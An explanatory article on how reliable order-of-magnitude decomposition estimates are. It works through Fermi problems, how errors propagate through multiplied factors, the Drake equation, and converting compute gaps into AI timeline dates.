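# How reliable are order-of-magnitude decomposition estimates in AI timelines and compute forecasts?

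## What is an order-of-magnitude decomposition, and how does it produce an AI forecast?

An order-of-magnitude decomposition is a way to estimate a quantity that is hard to look up or measure. The estimator splits the quantity into factors, makes a rough guess at each one, and multiplies the guesses. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 2,000 is one OOM above 200 and two above 20. Physicists call the result a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who set his classes problems of this kind. A direct estimate, by contrast, is a single guess at the whole quantity.

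Since at least 2020, researchers have used the technique to forecast how much computing power developers will put into training their largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems and, more ambitiously, the year AI will be able to transform the economy. Some factors in these forecasts are uncertain by many powers of ten, so the technique's reliability matters more here than in classroom physics problems.

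*Estimates and Fermi Calculations*, a section of OpenStax's university physics textbook, recommends keeping one significant figure in each factor and aiming only for the right order of magnitude. It also recommends bounding any factor that is hard to guess. For example, a moose weighs more than a person (of order 100 kg) and less than a car (of order 1,000 kg). Multiplying the two bounds and taking the square root gives about 300 kg. This value, the geometric mean, is halfway between the bounds in orders of magnitude, which makes it a sensible choice for a number that will be multiplied by other factors.

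### Piano tuners in Chicago

Fermi's best-known problem was to estimate the number of piano tuners in Chicago. NASA's solution, *Fermi's Piano Tuner Problem*, starts from a population of about 3 million. Four people per family gives 750,000 families. If one family in five owns a piano, the city has 150,000 pianos. A tuner who works on four pianos a day, five days a week, for 50 weeks services 1,000 a year. Dividing 150,000 by 1,000 gives 150 tuners. NASA puts the likely error at no more than a factor of 2 or 3, and rules out both 15 tuners and 1,500.

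Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner work the same problem in their book *Superforecasting* (extracted in Outlook Business). They guess that one person in a hundred owns a piano, then double the number of pianos to allow for schools, bars and concert halls. They assume a tuner spends two hours on each piano and works 1,600 hours a year, excluding travel.

| Factor | NASA | Tetlock and Gardner |
|---|---|---|
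| People in Chicago | 3,000,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Pianos per 100 people | 5 | 2 |
| Pianos in Chicago | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Tunings per piano per year | 1 (unstated) | 1 |
| Tunings per tuner per year | 1,000 | 800 |
| Piano tuners | 150 | 63 |

The answers differ by a factor of 2.4, or about 0.4 OOM. The table shows that nearly all of the difference comes from one line, the number of pianos per 100 people. Two people who had simply guessed 150 and 63 would have had no breakdown to compare. Both estimates also assume that every piano is tuned once a year. NASA never mentions this assumption, and Tetlock and Gardner call it a guess. If owners call a tuner only every second year, both answers are twice as high as they should be, and their rough agreement would not reveal the error.

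The available checks are rough. The psychologist Daniel Levitin, whose version Tetlock and Gardner adapted, found 83 listings for piano tuners in the Chicago yellow pages, many of them duplicates. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 350 repairers and tuners in the Chicago area in May 2023, but that figure covers every kind of instrument and a metropolitan area with more than three times the city's population. Both estimates hold up as order-of-magnitude answers against either number, but these checks can't support a finer judgment.

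### From FLOP to a year

An AI forecast of this type needs a milestone, usually transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) defined it by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The best-known forecast of its arrival, Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), estimated the computing power such a system would need from quantities such as the computation a human brain performs.

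These forecasts use computing power as their common measure. Developers train an AI system by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations, called FLOP, that gradually adjust it to its training data. The total number of FLOP is the system's training compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, gives several reasons for basing forecasts on training compute. It has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. Several methods that now work well are decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them with more compute. Larger training runs have also produced fairly regular gains in performance.

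The training compute of an existing system is often itself a decomposition estimate, because developers do not always publish the figure. Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates it for ImageGPT, OpenAI's 2020 image-generating model. OpenAI reported that training took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. A day has 86,400 seconds, the chip's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP per second, and real training runs reach perhaps 30% of the peak. Multiplying these gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's 90% interval for such estimates extends a factor of about 3 in either direction when the developer has reported the details, 10 when some inputs are ambiguous, and 31 when the estimate rests mostly on plausible ranges for unreported inputs. Epoch AI put its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in the widest class, so even the present-day starting point of a forecast can be uncertain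 by more than one OOM.

The forecast itself has two sides. On the requirement side, the forecaster estimates how many FLOP it would take to reach the milestone with the algorithms of some base year. Nobody has trained such a system, so this number has to come from an analogy or an extrapolation. On the supply side, the forecaster estimates how much compute developers will be able to afford, year by year:

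training compute = dollars spent on chips × FLOP per second per dollar × seconds of training

Some forecasters, including Cotra, use the cost of the training run instead of the cost of the chips. That figure already accounts for the run's length, so multiplying it by FLOP per dollar gives the run's total compute. Both methods are sound, as long as the forecaster doesn't count the length twice.

One more factor belongs on the supply side. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If better algorithms halve the requirement, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP accomplishes what 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have accomplished in the base year. Forecasters fold this gain into a quantity they call effective compute:

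effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates in OOM add. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM. Training costs have risen by a factor of 3.5 a year (0.54 OOM), and chip performance per dollar has risen by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023 (0.17 OOM). These two rates add up to 0.71 OOM a year, almost the same as the measured total, although the figures do not all cover the same years.

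A different split gives a slightly worse match. Epoch AI also divided the growth of training compute since 2018 into chip speed (1.41 times a year), number of chips (1.69 times) and training time (1.53 times). Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.6 times a year, against 4.17 times for training compute measured directly. Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to missing records, since many systems lack a figure for one or more of the three factors. Among systems with all three on record, the product grew 4.27 times a year. The mismatch could be found and explained because training compute had been measured directly, but no such cross-check exists for the requirement side of an AI forecast.

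The last step turns FLOP into time. The compute gap is the number of OOM between the effective compute available today and the amount the milestone needs, and

years to the milestone = compute gap ÷ yearly growth of effective compute in OOM

Suppose, for illustration, that a milestone needs 10³² FLOP with current algorithms. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The milestone would need 200,000 times as much, a gap of 5.3 OOM. Growth in training compute closes 0.7 OOM of that gap each year. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put algorithmic progress in 2024 at the equivalent of doubling compute every 5 to 14 months, or 0.26 to 0.72 OOM a year, and 0.5 is a reasonable middle. Together they close 1.2 OOM a year, so the 5.3 OOM gap would take about four and a half years to close.

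Serious forecasts refine this in two ways. First, they let growth slow as budgets and hardware run into limits, so the forecaster has to find the year in which two curves cross instead of doing one division. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's lay summary of Cotra's report, describes the crossing in money. At the prices of the time, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra projected that AI developers might eventually be able to spend a trillion dollars or more on a training run, so cheaper hardware and better algorithms would have to cover most of the remaining six OOM. Second, they replace each single number with a probability distribution, so the output is the probability of reaching the milestone by each year instead of a single date.

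### What it would take for such a forecast to be reliable

People who argue about these forecasts often conflate three different complaints, even though one can apply to a forecast without the others.

One way an estimate can be wrong is that its central value is far from the truth. The natural measure of this is the error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value or the reverse, whichever is at least 1. If Chicago really had 83 tuners, NASA's answer would have an error ratio of 1.8 and Tetlock and Gardner's would have one of 1.3. A ratio near 1 doesn't show that the individual factors are accurate, because one wrong guess can offset another. Tetlock and Gardner describe several of their own inputs as "black-box" guesses.

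A forecast can also have a reasonable central estimate but an error bar that is too narrow. The match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right is called calibration, and a single case is very little evidence of it. Tetlock and Gardner gave a 90% interval of 1.5 to 3.5 million for the population of Chicago. The interval contained the true figure, which is about 2.7 million according to Plus Magazine, but an absurdly wide interval would have contained it too. Only a long series of intervals can show whether nine in ten contain the truth. Calibration is harder still for a product of several factors, because the width of the final error bar depends on whether the errors in the factors are independent or tend to fall on the same side.

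The remaining complaint is that the list of factors is wrong. This is model error, and better values for the listed factors don't fix it. If Chicago's pianos are tuned every second year, NASA's answer should be 75, but its method would still give 150 even with a perfect census of people and pianos. In AI, compute may not be what holds developers back. Karnofsky notes that a developer also needs researchers, experiments and some way to give a system a huge number of attempts at the tasks that matter, and any of these could prove harder to get than chips. Model error can also make a forecast too late, if someone finds a much cheaper method than training one enormous model. Karnofsky thought Cotra's method the best available in 2021, but still considered its many assumptions a mark against its reliability.

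Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can't yet be fully scored because, by Muehlhauser's definition, it has not arrived. A forecaster who gave high odds to arrival in a year that has already passed has lost some credit, but any further judgment relies on opinion. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges the premises of Cotra's report impressively correct and its conclusion about twenty years too late. But it measures those twenty years against newer forecasts, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

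Forecasts of the inputs, by contrast, can be checked every year against records of training compute, hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated what steady growth from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 3 × 10²³ FLOP and released in 2020, would have implied for GPT-4 in March 2023. Growth of 4 times a year gives 10²⁵ FLOP, and 5 times a year gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵, between the two. But the test relied on hindsight, because Epoch AI had derived the growth rates from data that included later models. Data from before GPT-3 would have supported growth of anywhere from 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, which predicts about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. That range contains the estimate, but it is nearly one OOM wide after less than three years.

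## How do errors combine when uncertain factors are multiplied?

Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 reflected uncertainty in a single growth rate, but a full forecast multiplies several uncertain numbers. If five factors are each accurate to within a factor of 3, their product is accurate to within a factor of about 12 when the errors are independent, but only to within a factor of 243 when they are perfectly correlated.

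### Turning the product into a sum

Take an unknown that is the product of n factors, and divide the guess for each factor by its true value. A guess three times too high has an error of 3, and one three times too low has an error of 1/3. The error in the product is then the product of the n separate errors. Taking logarithms to base ten turns the multiplication into addition:

log error of the product = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

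Here e₁ is the log error of the first factor, and so on. A log error of 0 means a perfect guess, +1 a guess one OOM too high, and −1 a guess one OOM too low.

On a log scale, the errors of multiplied factors add, so the ordinary statistics of sums apply. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the spread (standard deviation) is its square root. If the errors are independent, so that the error in one factor gives no information about the error in another, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances. If they are correlated, each pair of factors also adds twice its covariance, which is the correlation between the two errors (a number between −1 and 1) multiplied by both spreads.

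Suppose that all n factors have the same spread s, and that every pair has the same correlation r. There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each of which adds 2rs². This gives

variance of the total = ns² + n(n − 1)rs²

spread of the total = s × √(n(1 + (n − 1)r))

If the log errors are independent and each follows a bell curve, their sum does too, and the product is lognormal. If the errors have some other shape, the sum of many independent errors still approaches a bell curve by the central limit theorem, provided each has finite variance and no single one dominates. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* (2021), a blog post, gives this as part of the reason Fermi estimation works as well as it does. People tend to apply the method to quantities that really are products of many things.

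### Five factors, each good to within three times

Suppose each of five factors has a 90% interval that extends a factor of 3 above and below its central estimate. A factor of 3 is 0.48 OOM, and the 90% interval of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so the standard deviation s is 0.29 OOM. The interval is a fixed multiple of s, so the square root in the formula scales both equally.

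If an estimate multiplies five factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3 (0.48 OOM) either way, the uncertainty in the product depends on how correlated the errors are. With independent errors, the product's interval is √5, or 2.24, times as wide as a single factor's on a log scale, so it reaches 1.07 OOM, or a factor of about 12, either way. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the multiplier is √15, or 3.87, and the interval reaches a factor of about 70 either way. With full correlation, the multiplier is 5 and the interval reaches a factor of 3⁵, or 243, either way.

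| Correlation between the errors | Stretch in the spread | 90% interval of the product, either way | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 12 times | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.00 | 27 times | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.87 | 70 times | 28 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 243 times | 264 |

People who multiply the five low ends together, and then the five high ends, also get 243. This assumes full correlation and makes the interval far too wide when the errors are independent. Assuming independence is probably more common in computer models, where a simulation draws every factor independently unless the forecaster programs a link between them. A correlation of only 0.2, which would be hard to notice in practice, increases the interval's reach from 12 times to 27.

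Errors in the factors of a compute forecast might be correlated because they share a cause. An investment boom, for example, would raise spending on training runs, pay for faster chip development and draw more researchers into improving algorithms, so a forecaster who underrates the boom would be too low on all three. The guide *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that correlated errors are especially dangerous for estimates made by multiplying factors.

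Negative correlation narrows the interval, because a high guess on one factor tends to come with a low guess on another. This happens when the forecaster knows the total and is unsure only how to divide it. If a company has reported its total training compute, anyone who overstates the number of chips must understate the work each chip did. With five factors, the lowest correlation that every pair can share is −0.25, at which point the formula gives a spread of zero.

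### The mean is not the median

A lognormal quantity is symmetrical in OOM but lopsided in ordinary units. Take the five independent factors and suppose the product has a median of 100, so that the truth is equally likely to lie above or below 100. The 90% interval runs from about 9 to about 1,170. The possible values on the high side are much further away, and they pull up the mean. For a lognormal,

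mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the spread in natural logarithms, which is the spread in OOM multiplied by 2.303. Here σ is 1.49, and the mean comes out at 3.05 times the median, or 305. The truth falls below this mean about 77% of the time.

People can mistake the median for the expected value because the usual method produces medians. A reader commenting on *making better estimates with scarce information*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people who fit a lognormal by taking the geometric mean of a low and a high percentile get the median, so their estimate will be too low if they treat it as the expected value.

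For a single unknown, such as the compute that a milestone needs, the median and its interval are better to report than the mean. If a formula only rises or only falls, applying it to the median gives the median of the result, so if growth is known, the median compute requirement converts directly into the median date. The mean doesn't convert this way, and it depends heavily on assumptions about the tail that nobody can check. In the table above, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 multiplies the mean by 9 but doesn't change the median.

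The mean is the right number for someone who has to pay for the outcome or add up many such quantities. A company budgeting for a hundred projects of uncertain cost will go far over budget if it plans on the median cost of each. A forecast for these purposes should also give the mean, labeled as such.

Medians of independent lognormal factors multiply to give the median of the product, and means of independent factors multiply to give the mean. Mixing medians and means in one calculation gives neither the median nor the mean of the product. Division needs more care, because the mean of 1/x is larger than 1 divided by the mean of x. If a piano tuner's yearly output is uncertain by a factor of 3 either way, dividing by its mean underestimates the mean number of tuners by a factor of 1.56.

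### A shared bias grows with every factor

The calculations so far assume that the guesses scatter around the truth. If every guess is instead off by the same factor b in the same direction, the product of n guesses is off by bⁿ. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives an example with two components that are each 20% too high, which makes the product 44% too high. With five such components, the product would be about 2.5 times the true value. A bias of about 1.6 times in each of five factors puts the product at the edge of the interval calculated by assuming independent errors, and a bias of 2 times puts it off by a factor of 32, far outside that interval.

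When uncertain factors are multiplied, the scatter from independent errors, measured in orders of magnitude, grows with the square root of the number of factors, while a bias shared by all the factors grows in proportion to their number. Going from four factors to sixteen therefore doubles the scatter and quadruples the bias. Repeating the estimate, or averaging the answers of several people who share the bias, reduces the scatter but doesn't remove the bias.

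When a formula divides one factor by another, overestimates of both partly offset. In the piano-tuner problem, this happens if an estimator overstates both the number of pianos, which is in the numerator, and the number each tuner can service, which is in the denominator. Errors don't cancel when a bias pushes every factor's contribution to the answer in the same direction. Optimism about AI would have this effect on a timeline forecast, because it would raise the guesses for spending, hardware and algorithms and lower the guess for the compute required.

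Positively correlated errors act like a shared bias whose size and direction the forecaster doesn't know. If n errors each have variance s² and every pair has correlation r, each error can be treated as the sum of a part shared by all factors, with variance rs², and an independent part, with variance (1 − r)s². The shared part enters the total n times, so it contributes n²rs² to the variance, while the independent parts contribute n(1 − r)s². With five factors and a correlation of 0.5, the shared part accounts for 12.5s² of the total variance of 15s². Each forecast contains only one draw of the shared part, so that error does not average out within the forecast.

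### When splitting beats a direct guess

Splitting a question helps if the parts, taken together, carry less error than a single guess at the whole. In logs the condition is

sum of the parts' variances + twice the sum of their covariances < variance of the direct guess

For the five factors above, splitting the estimate reduces uncertainty if the errors are independent and a direct guess would be uncertain by more than a factor of 12 in either direction. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that threshold rises to a factor of 70. If the guesses are also biased, a fair comparison requires adding the square of each method's total bias to its variance.

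*The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* derives the condition under which splitting an estimate into factors with independent errors reduces uncertainty, and tries it on the population of Chile. The blogger's first bounds for the whole, 1 million and 100 million, are 2 orders of magnitude apart, which gives a squared width of 4. Splitting the population into regions (between 5 and 30) and people per region (between 500,000 and 5 million) gives squared widths of 0.6 and 1. Their sum is 1.6, well below 4, so the rule favours splitting. It would still favour splitting if the two errors were fully correlated, since the total would then be about 3.2.

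The split estimate put Chile's population at 19 million, compared with an actual figure of about 18 million and a direct guess of 10 million. Some of that accuracy was luck, because two errors nearly cancelled. The estimate implied 12 regions when Chile has 16, and its figure for people per region was about 40% too high.

MacGregor and Armstrong report a case that went the other way. They asked people for the number of Argentine immigrants to the United States each year, either directly or in parts. Each part turned out to be as uncertain as the whole, as measured by the range that held the middle half of the answers. That range was 1.00 OOM for the direct guesses and 2.14 OOM for the recombined ones. The variance condition predicts this failure, since adding equally uncertain parts can only widen the total unless their errors offset each other. (How people fare on such questions in general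 is a matter for experiments.)

Adding factors therefore doesn't by itself make an estimate more accurate. If a forecaster replaces one factor, good to within 3 times, with two independent and equally uncertain ones, each new factor must be good to within 2.2 times for their product to be as accurate as the original. If the two have a correlation of 0.5, each must be good to within 1.9 times. More detail helps only when the new factors are ones the forecaster knows better, such as a published chip price or a census count.

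When errors are independent, every uncertain factor widens the spread of the product, measured in orders of magnitude (OOM). As the number of factors n grows, this spread grows like √n while the log of the product grows like n, so the spread shrinks as a fraction of the log. That fraction is not a good measure of uncertainty, because the size of a logarithm depends on the units. Stating a budget in cents instead of dollars adds 2 to its base-ten logarithm and leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

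### Why results from decision analysis don't carry over

In the 1990s, researchers in decision analysis, the formal study of difficult choices, studied error propagation in detail, and some of their results look more encouraging. Much of that work concerns multiattribute utility, a way of scoring options such as job offers by rating each one on pay, location and other attributes, giving each attribute a weight, and adding up the weighted ratings. In *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991) analysed how random error in the ratings affects the total score, and worked out when the total is more consistent than a single overall judgement.

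Cho (1992) found in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation* that in most cases the variance of the score falls as a person splits the judgement into more attributes, with smaller reductions at each step. This happens because the weights sum to one, which makes the score an average. Averaging five independent ratings of spread s cuts the spread to 0.45s, whereas multiplying five independent factors, each with spread s in logs, raises the log spread to 2.24s because every log error has a weight of one.

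The rule that more parts mean less noise is sound for weighted scores but not for products. Even for scores, it may be weaker than the theory suggests. Ravinder's *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* reports an experiment in which people made the same judgements twice. Judgements split into attributes had less random error than overall ones, but the number of attributes had no significant effect.

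In *Psychometric Investigations of Decomposition Methods in Subjective Probability Assessment*, Kleinmuntz set out to extend the theory to probability judgements. Kleinmuntz planned to use a mathematical model of error propagation to find where combining the parts improves consistency despite their errors, and where splitting fails to help. Mosleh and Bier's *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* (1992) is the closest work to a compute forecast. They consider a quantity split into several factors and argue that both the number of factors and the way the analyst recombines them can change the answer significantly, and that a poor choice can make it badly inaccurate.

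### Heavy tails and the widest factor

The lognormal rule assumes that very large errors are very rare. Suppose a factor's 90% interval runs from a third of the estimate to 3 times the estimate, with a 5% chance that the true value is above that range. If the factor is lognormal, the chance that the true value is more than 30 times the estimate is about 1 in 6 million. If the upper tail instead follows a power law, with the chance of exceeding a value falling tenfold each time the value rises tenfold, that chance is 1 in 200. Both distributions have the same 90% interval, so a forecaster can't tell them apart from the interval alone.

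With a tail like this, the formula for the mean fails, because the mean is infinite unless something caps the quantity. The middle of the distribution is much less affected. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* argues that a power law and a lognormal look alike in the region where most of the probability lies, which would explain why heavy tails do little harm to everyday estimates. That is a fair defence of a central estimate, but not of a forecast of, say, a 2% chance of some extreme outcome.

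The square-root rule can also fail when the log errors don't have finite variance. If they follow a Cauchy distribution, for example, the width of the sum of n independent errors grows in proportion to n. Five independent factors, each with a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way, would then give a product with a 90% interval of a factor of 243 either way, as wide as if the errors were perfectly correlated.

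Intervals that are too narrow are a more ordinary version of the problem than a Cauchy distribution, which few forecasters would use. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, almost half of the actual working times fell in the 1% tails of the programmers' own distributions, and splitting the projects into subtasks didn't fix this. Suppose that the five "90%" intervals, each a factor of 3 either way, contain the truth only half the time. Even with independent, lognormal errors, the true 90% interval for the product is then a factor of about 400 either way, while the forecaster would have reported a factor of 12.

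Because variances add, the most uncertain factor contributes far more to the total uncertainty than the rest. If one of the five factors is uncertain by 1,000 times either way and the other four by 3 times, the total is uncertain by about 1,400 times either way, assuming the factors are independent. Measuring the other four factors perfectly would only reduce this to 1,000 times. Halving the widest factor's interval, from 3 orders of magnitude either way to 1.5, would reduce it to about 60 times. AI forecasts can draw on measured history for the supply of compute but not for the amount required, so better data on chip prices may do very little to narrow the final error bar.

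### Multiplying best guesses about alien life

The Drake equation is a much-discussed example of these effects. It estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate of star formation, the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, and how long a detectable civilisation lasts. Published estimates are often large, yet nobody has found any sign of alien life, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox arises from multiplying single best guesses as though they were certain.

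"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", by Sandberg and colleagues, uses a toy model in which nine factors are multiplied to give the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product of the best guesses is one in a billion. For a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives an expected 100 civilisations and a 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of none. When the paper instead drew each factor at random from its range in repeated simulations, the galaxy had no civilisations 21.45% of the time.

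Multiplying the best guesses gives the correct mean of 100 civilisations because the factors are independent. But the median is about 9, and a substantial share of the draws fall below 1. It is therefore a mistake to calculate the chance of an empty galaxy as if the number of civilisations were known to be 100. Estimating the chance of any extreme outcome requires the whole distribution.

Sandberg and colleagues then applied the idea to the real equation in two ways. They built new estimates by picking a value for each factor at random from those in the published literature, and they also wrote down their own distributions for the seven factors. They treat us as alone in the galaxy if the expected number of civilisations is below 1, and as alone in the observable universe if it is below 10⁻¹⁰.

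| | Values resampled from the literature | Sandberg and colleagues' own distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of civilisations | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median number | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance of being alone in the galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Chance of being alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

With their own distributions, the mean is more than 80 million times the median, compared with 3 times in the five-factor example. The mean alone would suggest a crowded galaxy, while the median would suggest an empty one.

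Nearly all of the combined uncertainty in the Drake equation comes from one factor, the rate at which life begins on a habitable planet. That rate has a lognormal distribution with a spread of 50 orders of magnitude, while the other six factors together have a spread of about 2.6 orders of magnitude. When Sandberg and colleagues fixed the other six at the most optimistic published values, they still found a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

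That dependence is also the best objection to the paper. Nobody has measured how often life begins, so the spread of 50 OOM is a judgement. It extends mostly downward, because the fraction of planets with life can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small. Sandberg and colleagues' lowest values for the other six factors multiply to 10⁻⁵, so the product can fall below 10⁻¹⁰ only if fewer than one habitable planet in 100,000 develops life. If the fraction were between 1% and 100%, the chance of being alone in the observable universe would be zero, and the chance of being alone in the galaxy would drop from 52% to about 20%.

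Sandberg and colleagues have two replies. First, they centred the distribution on one origin of life per habitable planet, which they regard as generous, and they report that raising the centre by another 10 orders of magnitude changes little because the lower tail extends much further than that. Second, resampling estimates from the literature doesn't rely on their judgement about the spread, and it still gives a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Their 10% figure for the observable universe is much less certain, with a confidence interval of 0.2% to 20%.

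The replies support the general point better than they support the 38%, which still depends on how little one thinks is known about the origin of life. The case against multiplying best guesses doesn't depend on that judgement. No factor in the toy model has an extreme distribution, yet multiplying the best guesses makes the chance of an empty galaxy more than 42 orders of magnitude too low.

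## How does an error in compute become an error in a date?

Unlike the Drake equation, a compute forecast has to convert orders of magnitude (OOM) into years. The wait is the compute gap in OOM divided by g, the yearly growth of effective compute in OOM. An error of 1 OOM in the compute requirement moves the date by 1/g years, however wide the gap is. An error in g scales the whole wait, so it moves the date by more years when the gap is wide.

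If the gap is 12 OOM and compute grows by 0.556 OOM a year, or 3.6-fold, the wait is 21.6 years. If the milestone needs ten times more compute than the forecaster thought, the wait grows by 1.8 years. Growth that is only slightly slower, about 3.3-fold a year, adds the same delay. With a gap of only 2 OOM, growth would have to drop to about 2.35-fold a year to add 1.8 years.

### What an uncertain growth rate adds

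Suppose the forecaster knows the growth rate and gives the gap a 90% interval of 8 to 18 OOM. Dividing both ends by 0.556 OOM per year gives a wait of about 14 to 32 years. A ten-billion-fold uncertainty in the requirement becomes an 18-year range, so compute forecasts can look informative even when nobody knows the requirement well.

Now let growth be uncertain too, by a factor of 2 either way. It could then be anywhere from 0.28 to 1.11 OOM a year (1.9 to 13 times). Treat the gap and the growth rate as independent lognormals. The lognormal here describes the number of OOM in the gap, not the number of FLOP. The wait is a quotient, so the variances of the two logarithms add:

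- The gap's interval reaches a factor of 1.5 either way, which is a spread of 0.25 in natural logarithms and a variance of 0.06.
- Growth's interval reaches a factor of 2 either way, which is a spread of 0.42 and a variance of 0.18.
- The total variance is 0.24, so the spread is 0.49 and the 90% interval reaches a factor of 2.2 either way.

That gives about 10 to 48 years, and growth supplies about three quarters of the variance.

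Algorithmic progress, one of the main parts of the growth rate, is hard to measure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated it at about 3.5 times a year (0.55 OOM), with a 95% confidence interval that works out at 1.9 to 37 times (0.29 to 1.57 OOM). Researchers know the growth of training compute much better, so a factor of 2 is probably too wide a margin of error for today's combined rate, but the formula needs the average rate over the whole wait.

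The compute gap and the growth rate are also unlikely to be independent. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy applied the same division to the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He put the gap at about 4 OOM, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. At an average of 0.5 OOM a year, 4 OOM takes 8 years. He points out that if advanced AI is easy to build, the gap is smaller and developers also cross it faster, because they will still be using a small share of the world's AI chips and can quickly increase that share. Small gaps therefore tend to come with fast growth. In the illustrative example, a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of the gap and the growth rate would widen the interval from 10–48 years to about 8–56.

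### Why the tail is on the late side

The 10-to-48-year interval extends 12 years below its median of 21.6 and 27 years above it. Much of this asymmetry comes from dividing by an uncertain growth rate. The milestone arrives 7 years sooner if growth is 0.278 OOM a year higher than expected, but 22 years later if growth is lower by the same amount. The wait can't be less than zero, but it increases without limit as growth approaches zero. The mean wait in the example is about 24 years, which is above the median.

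Davidson's simulations, which repeatedly drew the uncertain inputs at random, have the same skewed shape. The median time from 20% to 100% automation was 2.9 years. The 10th percentile was 0.8 years, the 90th was 12.5 and the 99th was 28. These figures cover only the runs that reached full automation by 2100, so the true late tail is longer. A forecast that gives its date as "plus or minus ten years" doesn't show this skew.

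### How far can a trend be extended?

The example holds growth constant for two decades or more. Many technologies have long records of steady exponential change, which can be used to check how well such trends continue. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tests this for costs. It uses a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new level, whereas a straight-line fit assumes that it returns to the line.

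The forecaster doesn't know the true drift, so they estimate it as the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it from today's cost. The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is then

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, which would occur even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging m noisy changes, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m. The same drift error recurs every year, so its contribution to the squared error grows with the square of the horizon. This term exceeds the τ term once the horizon is longer than the record. The table gives the typical error, the square root of the formula, in multiples of K.

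| Horizon | 5-year record | 16-year record | 33-year record | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 20 years | 10.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

In practice the forecaster must also estimate K from the same record. With five yearly changes, this doubles the expected ratio of the squared error to the estimated K².

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and milk. At each possible past date, they fitted the drift to the five most recent yearly changes, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Across 6,391 forecasts, the squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as it predicts.

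Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to shocks that persist, so unusually fast or slow years come in runs. Adding this correlation to the model reproduced the errors well at nearly every horizon up to 20 years. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose the strength of the correlation (0.63) to fit those errors, while the individual records suggested only about 0.25. Errors fell as the fitting window grew from 4 years to 16. Beyond about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few records extend that far.

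The test also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster working at the time would not have known which ones to drop.

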